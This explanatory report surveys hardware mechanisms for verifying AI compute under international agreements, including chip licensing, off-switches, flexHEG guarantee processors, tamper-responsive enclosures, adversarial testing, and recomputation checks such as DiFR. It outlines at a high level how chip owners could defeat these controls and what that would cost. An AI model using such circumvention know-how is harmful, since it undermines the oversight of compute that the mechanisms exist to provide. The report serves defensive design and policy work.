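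Companies already sell chips with related restrictions. Intel On Demand makes customers buy licences to unlock some features of its processors, and in 2021 Nvidia limited the speed at which some of its gaming GPUs could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than the mining limit, since the chip doesn't have to detect what kind of work it is doing. These products show that licensing can work commercially, but they are weaker evidence about security, because a customer who wants a cheaper server feature has much less to gain from breaking the lock than a smuggler with 2,400 stolen GPUs.

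The firmware version of licensing depends on a few checks, and defeating any one may be enough to bypass it. If an attacker gets altered firmware past secure boot, the licence code never runs. A bug in a single signed release has a similar effect on every chip that still accepts that release.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a new chip design to remove this weakness. Designers would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, such as a switch that routes data. Each block would generate its own random number, check its own licence and stop its piece of logic when the licence's allowance ran out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging nearby circuits. The blocks store only the regulator's public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal.

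A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the budget for each block is tight, because protecting it against voltage glitches and attackers who read secrets from power use takes extra circuitry. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the transistors, so area is probably not the main obstacle. A chipmaker would also have to put the blocks into a product and check that they never stop a legitimate customer's work. A logical flaw common to all the blocks would defeat all of them at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

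Extra blocks offer no protection if someone steals the regulator's signing key, because the thief could then issue unlimited licences. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would eventually stop. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several independent parties, keeping backups in different places and making each licence last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre.

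Treaty drafters have been cautious about relying on licences. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that three included firmware-based offline licensing, while seven included on-site inspectors.

### Limits on links and outgoing data

Another way to limit training is to restrict how fast chips can exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the "fixed set", each chip communicates at full speed only with a predefined group. In the "adjustable cap", chips check one another's cryptographic identities, and a regulator can raise or lower the number that may connect. Ansari discusses a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside the authorised group. This limit may be too high to stop a determined developer. Updates for a model with 10¹¹ parameters, at two bytes each, total 200 gigabytes and would take 200 seconds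 to send at that speed. INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered machines, synchronised its updates only once every 38 minutes. Developers have so far trained models of up to 10 billion parameters in this way, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. But a much lower limit would also hamper legitimate scientific computing, and Ansari found no quantitative study of where to set the limit.

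Limits on data leaving a data centre are more promising as protection for model weights, since users receive mostly text. Basic limits are easy to write in software, but Longview Philanthropy wanted limits that could withstand an insider or a foreign intelligence service. It proposed competitions in which some teams build limiters and others try to break them.

### How a flexHEG would work

The idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In an early version, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), instructions had to pass through a "compliance processor" before the AI chip could load them. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report from James Petrie and Onni Aarne, published in 2025. They widened the definition to include flexHEGs that only verify claims about a chip's use, making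 automatic enforcement optional.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of that report, describes the basic arrangement. One or more AI chips sit alongside an auxiliary guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure, a casing that resists or reveals tampering. The guarantee processor checks the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip against a set of rules and produces a signed certificate. It can also block the computation if its owner or a government has configured it to enforce the rules.

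For this to work, the guarantee processor must have access to the actual data entering and leaving the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component on the chip's only data path. It can read the traffic, encrypt it and control which other chips receive the decryption keys. This gives the guarantee processors a reliable record of which chips are working together, even if they have little information about what happens inside the AI chip.

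This record would let a developer prove a compute total without revealing the model. In the example run, the proof would work as follows.

1. Every chip restarts, which clears earlier results from its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. While the chip works, the interlock adds the chip's operations to its own count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its table of counts. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own table and, for chips already there, keeps the higher count.
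4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor adds up the table and signs a certificate that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

The table has to list every chip separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a table for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, so one for 10,000 chips would take about 0.3 megabytes.

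A developer could still cheat by splitting a large run in two and loading the half-trained model into the second run as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock would log a fingerprint of all incoming data. Either an auditor would later have to confirm what the data was, or the chips would have to wait before using it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months.

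The person checking the certificate learns that the total is below the limit, but nothing about the model's size, code or data. The certificate is only as reliable as the count in step 2. An interlock on the network can monitor data moving between chips but not the arithmetic inside them, so it would have to estimate the count from the chip's own counters, instructions or power use, which brings back the problem of metering.

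Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious solution is for the developer's software to declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would then recalculate a random sample and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the declared results is false and the processor checks *n* of them at random, the chance that it misses every false one is

*(1 − f)ⁿ*

With 1% false and 1,000 checks, the chance of finding nothing false is about 1 in 23,000. The processor can therefore be far less powerful than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

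Sampling finds declared operations with wrong results but misses undeclared ones. To detect those, the processor would need other evidence, such as whether the chip used more time or power than the declared work should take. The declarations would also be too large to send to one place for checking. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes a second per chip, the example run would produce 15 gigabytes on each chip and 150 terabytes in all. Researchers don't yet know how well this scheme would work against an owner who tries to cheat.

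### Who could change the rules

A flexHEG's rules are software, so someone has to control the updates. A company that only wants to prove things to its customers could control its own updates. For a treaty, the guarantee processor would accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed it. With five states and a threshold of four, no single state could impose a rule or block one, but any two could block one together. A higher threshold protects members from unwanted rules but makes urgent security fixes harder to approve. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small changes, such as adjusting a number within an agreed range.

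If the device only issues certificates, updates can be voluntary, because each certificate shows which version of the rules it used. Enforcing rules is harder because an owner could ignore a stricter update. Petrie and Aarne would prevent this with offline licensing, in which each licence specifies the oldest version the chip may run. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay a new rule by at most three months.

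Owners may worry that later updates will take away more and more of what they paid for. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggested a permanent fallback, a minimal set of rules that any owner could always return to. These rules might limit only how many chips can work together. But nobody could force owners to repair a security flaw in the fallback, so a single bad bug might weaken the system for the life of the chips.

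The third part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides possible treaties into those that rely on verification and those that build common rules into the chips. Either kind could also let the parties intervene at their discretion. The rules might cover a chip's location or the safety tests a model must pass during training. Verification looks politically easier to start with, since a state can refuse to produce a certificate but can't easily refuse a shutdown.

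### Firmware, retrofit or new silicon

Developers could put these mechanisms into chips in three ways.

| Route | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | New code on processors already in the chip | Reaches chips already sold | Needs the maker's signature and relies on existing security |
| Retrofit | A new network card, or a device in a spare slot | Outsiders can build it for several kinds of chip | Easier to detach or to feed false data |
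| New silicon | A guarantee processor or security blocks in the chip itself | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Needs the maker to redesign the chip and misses all older ones |

A guarantee program running as firmware on Nvidia's chips could monitor much more than an outside device could. Each GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and the program could run on a group of them that has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. But other governments would have trouble auditing the program because the chip's design is secret.

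For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 already has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle 100 gigabytes a second. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary in its data centres, which is good evidence that the card is a sensible place for such a device. Traffic inside a rack, where up to 72 of Nvidia's recent GPUs communicate over NVLink, doesn't pass through the network card. This gap is tolerable for frontier training because 10,000 chips would fill about 139 racks, which would have to exchange data with each other. It would matter more if small clusters became able to train dangerous models.

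A device in a spare slot could read the GPU's memory directly without slowing the main traffic. But its readings would pass through other components that a sophisticated owner might tamper with. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which encrypts data to protect it from the machine's operator, also blocks this kind of reading, at least in the version that Petrie and Aarne examined.

Building security hardware into new chips offers the best security but takes the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise predicts that older chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none. A treaty signed before these chips are replaced would depend on retrofits and firmware, or on equipment outside the chip.

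### Points of failure and the cost in performance

Ansari objects to the flexHEG mainly because it concentrates everything in one guarantee processor. One processor in one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but whoever breaks it controls the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third. This protects against one dishonest supplier but does little against a flaw in the program all three run.

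The number of guarantee processors on each chip may matter less than whether an attack that works on one chip also works on others, as with stolen keys in location checks. Even one guarantee processor per chip is enough if unlocking each chip takes weeks of laboratory work.

Most of the slowdown comes from encryption. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations, and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations an H100 can do each second.

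| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 billion | 0.5% |
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 billion | 3% |
| The chip's main memory | 3,000 billion | 11% |

Encrypting all memory traffic would add about two days to the 17-day run if the GPU did the work itself. Dedicated circuits could do it instead, but they would need extra space and power. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre owners would ordinarily accept an overhead of 1% to 2%, or 5% if a regulation required it. By that standard, only network traffic has a low enough overhead to be encrypted without a legal requirement, which is another argument for the network card. These figures are rough calculations, not measurements, and in April 2026 Ansari still considered how much a guarantee processor would reduce performance an open engineering question.

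Reliability may be as expensive as encryption. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms can disrupt a large cluster. If each guarantee processor wrongly stopped its chip just once every five years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have five or six stops a day. Developers already deal with broken chips in large training runs by saving progress and restarting, but they would not want another source of failures.

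### What exists now

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates the mechanisms most needed for treaties among the least mature. The table lists each of these mechanisms with its rating and its most advanced version.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Most advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Ordinary counters in commercial GPUs |
| Licences built on existing attestation | Near-term | Secure boot and attestation in commercial GPUs; a published licence design |
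| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Intel On Demand, on general-purpose processors |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | A circuit design |
| Limits on links, in the chip | Speculative | Proposals |
| Limits on cluster size, outside the chip | Near-term | Existing network equipment |
| Claims verified by a flexHEG | Requires R&D | Partial prototypes |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Proposals |

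Ansari took the more conservative rating where sources disagreed, and the difference can be large. Petrie thought in 2024 that a chipmaker could build a firmware-only licence in months, because the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. The "near-term" rating fits that version, but Ansari puts a licence that would hold up against a state with physical access to the chip in the R&D category. Joint approval also looks less ready than the cryptography behind it. Checking that four of five signatures are valid is routine, but nobody has worked out who would hold the keys, or what should happen to a training run when one of the parties doesn't answer.

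The flexHEG prototypes cover only parts of the design. In August 2024, Petrie and his co-authors reported work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They said the unit was not meant to meet all their security requirements. Another prototype monitors a chip's power use from outside. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on signed records of how a developer trained a model, using security features already in commercial processors. This software can show what a developer ran on a given machine, but it can't stop the developer from running something else without it.

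Offline licensing has a detailed design, and related commercial products exist, but in 2025 Longview was still looking for someone to build a prototype, preferably on current Nvidia hardware. Money alone may not be enough to build one on that hardware, because the GPU won't boot firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. An outside team could demonstrate the licence logic on a programmable chip, which would test the procedure but not the security of the GPU.

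Outsiders have more freedom with the flexHEG, because they can design an open-source guarantee processor without a chipmaker's permission and test declared operations and automatic checks on a commercial programmable network card. Petrie and Aarne consider reliable logging of declared operations the most valuable breakthrough available, and recommend it for a major research project. If the logging works on the network card, engineers could later move the same programs into a chip. Testing on the card would also show chipmakers whether an owner can easily fool the logging before they spend years designing it into their products.

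## Tamper protection and adversarial testing

A hardware-enabled mechanism usually sits in a building controlled by the party it constrains, and that party may have years to study it. An owner might steal the key used for location checks, bypass the secure boot that a licence relies on, or feed false data to a flexHEG's guarantee processor. Researchers with physical access have recently broken the protected environments in processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). If owners have a motive to cheat, the mechanism therefore needs its own physical protection.

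### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to get into. For example, Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small key-storage device whose circuitry is covered in epoxy resin. Tamper evidence is a trace, such as a torn seal, that an inspector can find later. Tamper detection uses sensors to pick up an intrusion as it happens. Tamper response is the device's automatic reaction to a detected intrusion, usually erasing its keys.

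Tamper evidence may be enough when the aim is to verify what an owner has done, as long as someone inspects the chips. Petrie and Aarne expect it to be quicker and simpler to build than a tamper-response system, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Nuclear inspectors already depend on it, with more than 23,000 seals in place according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doing that undetected on thousands of chips would be much harder. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

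Rules about future use need a response to tampering. Otherwise an owner who no longer cares about being caught could open the device, remove the mechanism and keep using the chip.

### From a broken wire to an erased key

The usual design for a tamper-responsive enclosure works as follows.

1. The maker embeds a fine conductor in the walls, in a winding pattern or a mesh, and records its normal electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge).
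2. A circuit inside keeps repeating the measurement. A battery powers it when the server is off or in transit.
3. Drilling or cutting through the wall breaks or shifts the conductor, and the reading moves outside its permitted range.
4. A response circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key with which the chip signs its statements.
5. If the enclosure also has to enforce rules, the circuit permanently disables the chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it.

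Petrie and colleagues keep the response circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. This should matter to buyers, because without that separation their chips would contain a remote kill switch.

A chip that can't sign anything because it lacks its key can still compute. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each chip send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate when the signal stops. Disabling the chip doesn't depend on investigators but is harder to engineer. Fuses have to be part of the chip's design, so a retrofitted enclosure needs some other way to disable the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests that destroyed the chip in some arrangements and failed in others. Any product would also have to meet safety and permit rules.

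False alarms also become expensive when an enclosure destroys chips. If false alarms ruined one chip in 1,000 each year, an owner would lose about 0.5% of the chips over five years. At one in 100, the loss would be about 5%, which is the most that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would accept for a mechanism required by regulation. The enclosure must therefore average hundreds of chip-years between false alarms, and a laboratory can't show that by testing a few units.

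### Keys made from the enclosure itself

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small manufacturing differences into a secret number. In an enclosure, the device can measure the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the wall and calculate its key from the results, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off. If someone drills through the wall during that time, the measurements no longer produce the right key.

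This removes the need for a battery. But the readings drift a little with temperature and age, so the device needs error correction that tolerates ordinary drift but not a drill hole. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) cites work on such enclosures, including a batteryless envelope that Vincent Immler and colleagues presented in 2018. Immler is now at Oregon State University, whose *Vincent Immler* page lists a 2018 best-paper prize for an anti-tamper envelope.

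PUFs suit verification better than enforcement. Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so the enclosure may need active sensors as well. Losing the key would disable a chip only if the key protected something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every chip, and that a single employee of the chipmaker could leak it.

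### Chip, board, tray or rack

Designers have to decide how much hardware to put inside the protected boundary.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Protection starts early in the supply chain, and attackers need advanced tools | The barrier has to be thin and let heat through |
| Board | One breach exposes only one AI chip | It has to fit each board's layout and cooling |
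| Tray | It can follow standard server dimensions | One fault can affect several chips |
| Rack | Most traffic between chips stays inside | One breach exposes dozens of chips |

Larger enclosures are probably faster to design, because they need less tailoring to each chip, but they have to be opened more often for repairs. Suppose 2% of chips need a repair each year. The chance that an enclosure needs opening in a given year is then 2% if it holds one chip, 15% if it holds a tray of eight, and 77% if it holds a rack of 72. Over five years, about seven chips in the rack would need a repair.

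The owner could install spares at the start and leave failed chips in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. Alternatively, authorised technicians could open the enclosure and reseal it while inspectors watch, but the technicians or inspectors could be bribed or deceived.

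VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This encryption could let designers shrink the physically protected area from the whole rack to each board without exposing data on the cables.

Heat may determine the choice. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Cooling a server with eight of them takes about half a cubic metre of air a second if the air warms by 15°C, and all of it has to pass through holes in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio waves to check that nobody has disturbed the foam. Water warming by 10°C could remove the same heat through narrow pipes at about a quarter of a litre a second. The pipes could also form a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

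Liquid-cooled servers therefore look easier to enclose, and liquid cooling is already common in the newest systems. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists an eight-GPU Blackwell server in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions, and a liquid-cooled 72-GPU rack. A retrofit for older air-cooled servers may be harder to build than an enclosure for new ones. That would be a problem for Longview Philanthropy, which wanted enclosures that fit existing Nvidia GPUs with little loss of performance.

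### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store keys and encrypt data. It covers the physical casing, access control, self-tests and the erasure of keys, among other things. The standard has four levels. For hardware, level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and level 3 also requires the module to respond when someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires it to detect and respond to tampering anywhere on the casing, and to have protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

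In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about the physical defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how long a state laboratory would need to break in.

These modules are much easier to protect than an AI server. They are small, consume little power and rarely need repair, so a maker can seal one completely. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* explains that makers put a whole multi-chip system in a secure box because designing defences into every chip takes too long and costs too much. A box around an AI server has to let out about 10 kilowatts of heat.

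The buyer's interests differ too. A bank that buys a key-storage module wants its protection to work and guards the room where it is kept, whereas a HEM's owner may be the attacker and can practise on as many spare units as it can afford. A FIPS certificate shows that a laboratory tested the module against the standard, but it does not include an estimate of what defeating 1,000 modules would cost. Longview calls the standard a good starting point and expects AI chips to need new research.

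### Prototypes and published measurements

In *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for tamper detection, a way to disable the chip and an offline power source. It wanted projects to move from a technology readiness level of 2–4 to 6–7, with convincing prototypes within 12 months. It then recommended grants to the start-up TamperSec and several university groups, including Oregon State, the University of Southern California, and a joint project of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

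TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware and says its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications. Its recruitment notice describes sensor layers, networks of conductive traces, and tests under heat and electromagnetic interference. This is sensible work, but the notice gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

In *ChipletQuake*, which lists no funder, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) at Worcester tried to make one part of a processor check its neighbours for physical changes. Many advanced processors combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, on a base with a shared power supply. A physical change to any of them slightly alters how the supply responds to a varying load. The team put 32 monitoring blocks on one chiplet. Each block could draw power at chosen frequencies and measure the resulting voltage changes, and the team compared these readings with a stored reference.

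The team tested this on a programmable AMD chip with three such chiplets. From the readings, they could distinguish a design with 129 connections through the base from one with 133, and could detect a small malicious circuit, built to leak an encryption key, in a neighbouring chiplet. However, they imitated tampering by reprogramming the chip rather than cutting or probing it. They also didn't measure false alarms over years of use or across large temperature changes. To use the method in a GPU, the chipmaker would probably have to build it in.

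The most informative numbers come from a German team outside this grant round. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, placed two antennas inside a working desktop computer. Radio waves bounce around the case in a pattern that changes when an object enters. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 mm wide through 250 holes in the lid, to a depth of 20 mm. With 7 GHz of radio bandwidth, the system detected the needle at every position, but using a band that wide can break radio regulations. With only 20 MHz, the system missed 77% of the positions in one test.

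The team then added a panel of 64 small reflectors, which software can switch to change the pattern. They also turned on a fan, which disturbs the radio waves much as an intruder would.

| Fan | Reflectors | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Random | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| On | Random | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| On | Random | Raised for the fan | 0% | 77% |
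| On | Optimised | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| On | Optimised | Reset for the fan | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors restored most of the performance lost because of the fan. But at one measurement a minute, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would produce about 35 alarms a day, too many for any response that destroys the chip. The last row shows better results, though the system still missed nearly a quarter of the needles. An air-cooled AI server has many fans, and the team left the effects of humidity and ageing for later work. One practical advantage of radio sensing is that technicians can record a new reference after an authorised repair.

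Both experiments are good laboratory work at roughly level 4. Neither involved an AI chip at full power, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that adapting existing enclosures to AI hardware may take substantial work.

### Paying people to break the devices

Adversarial testing means paying specialists to attack a mechanism before a real adversary does. Longview Philanthropy offered to fund it in three forms. A hired team works for months on one device and can learn its design in depth, but tends to try the attacks it knows best. A closed contest admits several vetted teams and pays for their time and equipment, so it costs more but covers more approaches. An open contest lets anyone try for a prize, and suits software better than enclosures because software costs nothing to copy, while testers destroy enclosures as they work.

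Testers could avoid using up GPUs in many enclosure tests by substituting a heater with the same heat output and a cheap board that holds a secret key. Tests of secure boot or key storage need the real chip, and Longview was especially interested in flaws in those features that no update can repair.

A successful attack is easy to value, since it either leads to a repair or stops a funder from backing a bad design. A failed attack is worth less than it looks. Suppose a funder thinks an enclosure has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and hires a team that would find such a flaw 70% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

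*0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 23%*

If the funder instead runs an open contest with only a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and nobody finds it, the chance that the flaw exists falls only from 50% to 47%. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security unless capable people tried to win it. A funder could estimate a team's success rate by planting known flaws in some of the test units and counting how many the team finds.

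Testers should also have the full design, because a state can buy a few enclosures and take them apart. A test against uninformed attackers is weak evidence that an enclosure would withstand an informed one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally required grantees to publish their work but allowed exceptions for tamper-evident components, because publication might make them less effective. That exception is reasonable for a seal, but keeping an enclosure's design secret also makes it harder to persuade a foreign government that it contains no back door.

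The most useful result of adversarial testing would be an estimate of how much it costs to defeat each additional device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find this cost hard to estimate. A test report that gives the hours, the equipment and the number of chips ruined would help, even if the attack succeeded.

### When detection deters

Longview Philanthropy argues that a hardware-enabled mechanism can deter tampering without being tamper-proof. Cheating is worthwhile only when the gain, minus the cost of tampering, exceeds the chance of discovery times the loss if discovered. Suppose a government has declared 10,000 chips under a treaty and wants to free 1,000 of them for a secret project worth $300 million. Defeating each chip's enclosure costs $20,000, or $20 million in total, which leaves a net gain of $280 million. If discovery would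 cost the government $1 billion in sanctions, any chance of discovery above 28% deters it.

Random checks can reach that easily. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting of 0.1% of a data centre's records. With one enclosure in ten compromised, inspectors who recognise tampering 80% of the time would have an 8% chance of finding it in each enclosure they pick at random. If they examined 50, their chance of finding at least one compromised enclosure would be 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or 98%.

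Accidental damage weakens this result. If rough handling breaks the seals on 1% of honest enclosures, inspectors will find at least one broken seal in 40% of their visits to an honest site, and no government will impose sanctions on that basis. Inspectors could instead accuse a site only if they find at least three broken seals in the sample. They would then accuse an honest site in about 1.4% of visits and still catch the cheat about 83% of the time. So the argument still holds with imperfect seals, provided that somebody has measured how often they break by accident.

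Tamper evidence won't deter a government that expects to lose only $200 million if caught, even if discovery is certain. It also fails when the violation takes little time. Ten thousand chips can do 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about 17 days, so a government that wants one training run could finish it between two yearly inspections and accept the consequences. Only a tamper response or continuous monitoring helps in that case.

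Smugglers have little to lose from discovery, so *C* must be high enough to deter them. If a smuggler makes $16,000 on each chip and the chip needs a licence to run, an enclosure that costs $20,000 per chip to defeat makes smuggling unprofitable even without inspections. But much of that cost may be research that the smuggler pays for only once. If finding the method costs $10 million and applying it costs $2,000 per chip, the average cost per chip is $12,000 for 1,000 chips and $3,000 for 10,000, so smuggling is profitable again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was right to ask for protection that keeps attacks expensive on every chip and makes them fail often.

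All of these sums depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A government with enough undeclared chips has no reason to tamper with a sealed enclosure, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect undeclared chips to be where enforcement fails first.

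## Verification equipment outside the chip

Engineers can also put monitoring equipment elsewhere in the data centre, without modifying the chips. A device on a network cable can record what enters and leaves a cluster, and a sensor on a power cable can show how heavily the chips are being used. Neither needs firmware signed by Nvidia, and inspectors could take the devices away for testing and fit replacements. For a donor who wants to make agreements on AI verifiable, this equipment is the closest alternative to hardware-enabled mechanisms.

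Amodo, a British hardware engineering company, is building equipment to check claims about what a data centre is doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of such claims. An operator might want to prove that its data centre does inference but no training, that it serves a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that its training follows agreed code and data.

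### Recomputation

Recomputation means redoing part of a data centre's work on a second machine to check that the operator described it truthfully. For example, it could be used to check a data centre's claim that it runs only one declared model.

1. An inspector fits a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, to every cable connecting the cluster to the outside.
2. A processor attached to the tap turns each packet of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the packet. The inspector's equipment stores the hashes, and the operator stores the full data.
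3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator loads the matching prompts and replies, along with the model's weights, onto trusted hardware, a small cluster that both sides have examined.
4. The trusted hardware checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the prompts and compares the results with the recorded replies.
5. The inspector learns whether they match but doesn't see the prompts or the weights.

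The operator can't rewrite the record later, because the new version wouldn't match the hashes. Storing the record is cheap if the taps cover only traffic with users. A service that produces a million tokens a second at four bytes each generates about 350 gigabytes of replies a day. Taps between machines inside a cluster have to handle far more data. A single 400-gigabit link can carry over 4 petabytes a day, so the inspector would have to choose samples quickly and let the operator delete the rest.

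Even if the replies are genuine, the chips may have done other work too, so the inspector also has to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the same time. Suppose the replies account for the time of 9,500 chips out of 10,000. The other 500 would be hard to use for a secret frontier run, because they would need almost a year to train the example model from the metering calculation, which the whole cluster could train in 17 days. But a real service has quiet hours, and an operator could report most of the cluster as idle overnight while using it to train a model. Inspectors therefore need other sensors as well as recomputation.

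### Rounding errors and the DiFR method

Rerunning a prompt on the same model often produces a different reply, even when the operator is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different replies.

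Their method, short for "divergence from reference", measures whether a difference is small enough for rounding to explain. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If the operator and the inspector use the same seed, they should choose the same token unless rounding tips the balance. For each token in the reply, the trusted hardware calculates

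*δ = z(v) − z(c)*

where *z* is a token's total score after the noise, *v* the token that the trusted hardware would choose, and *c* the token in the operator's record. If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. Suppose the trusted hardware gives "river" 14.20 and "stream" 14.17, and the operator's record has "stream". The difference is 0.03, which rounding could easily cause. If the record has a word with a total of 9.20, the difference is 5, and the operator probably ran something else. The method caps extreme values, averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

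Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished honest replies from those of a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. Such cheating matters for a treaty because an operator could free chips for training by secretly serving the 4-bit model, which needs about a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original. Subtler compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

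Rerunning a reply also takes less chip time than producing it. A model normally generates one token at a time, but the trusted hardware already has the full reply and can process all its tokens together, often three to five times faster. Checking 1% of the output of 10,000 chips would then take about 20 to 33 chips.

The shared seed is essential. A simpler test without it checks only whether the declared model would be likely to write such a reply. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the compressed model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, until its replies looked as likely as the declared model's own. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, while DiFR still worked.

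DiFR was less reliable when the honest runs came from a mixture of Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic version could no longer detect a small change in temperature or a bug that affected 1% of tokens. Averaging the scores differently restored good results, and neither fault would free up many chips anyway. The choice of inference software caused a larger problem, because one common program differed from another by about as much as deliberate compression did. An agreement would therefore have to specify the software as well as the model.

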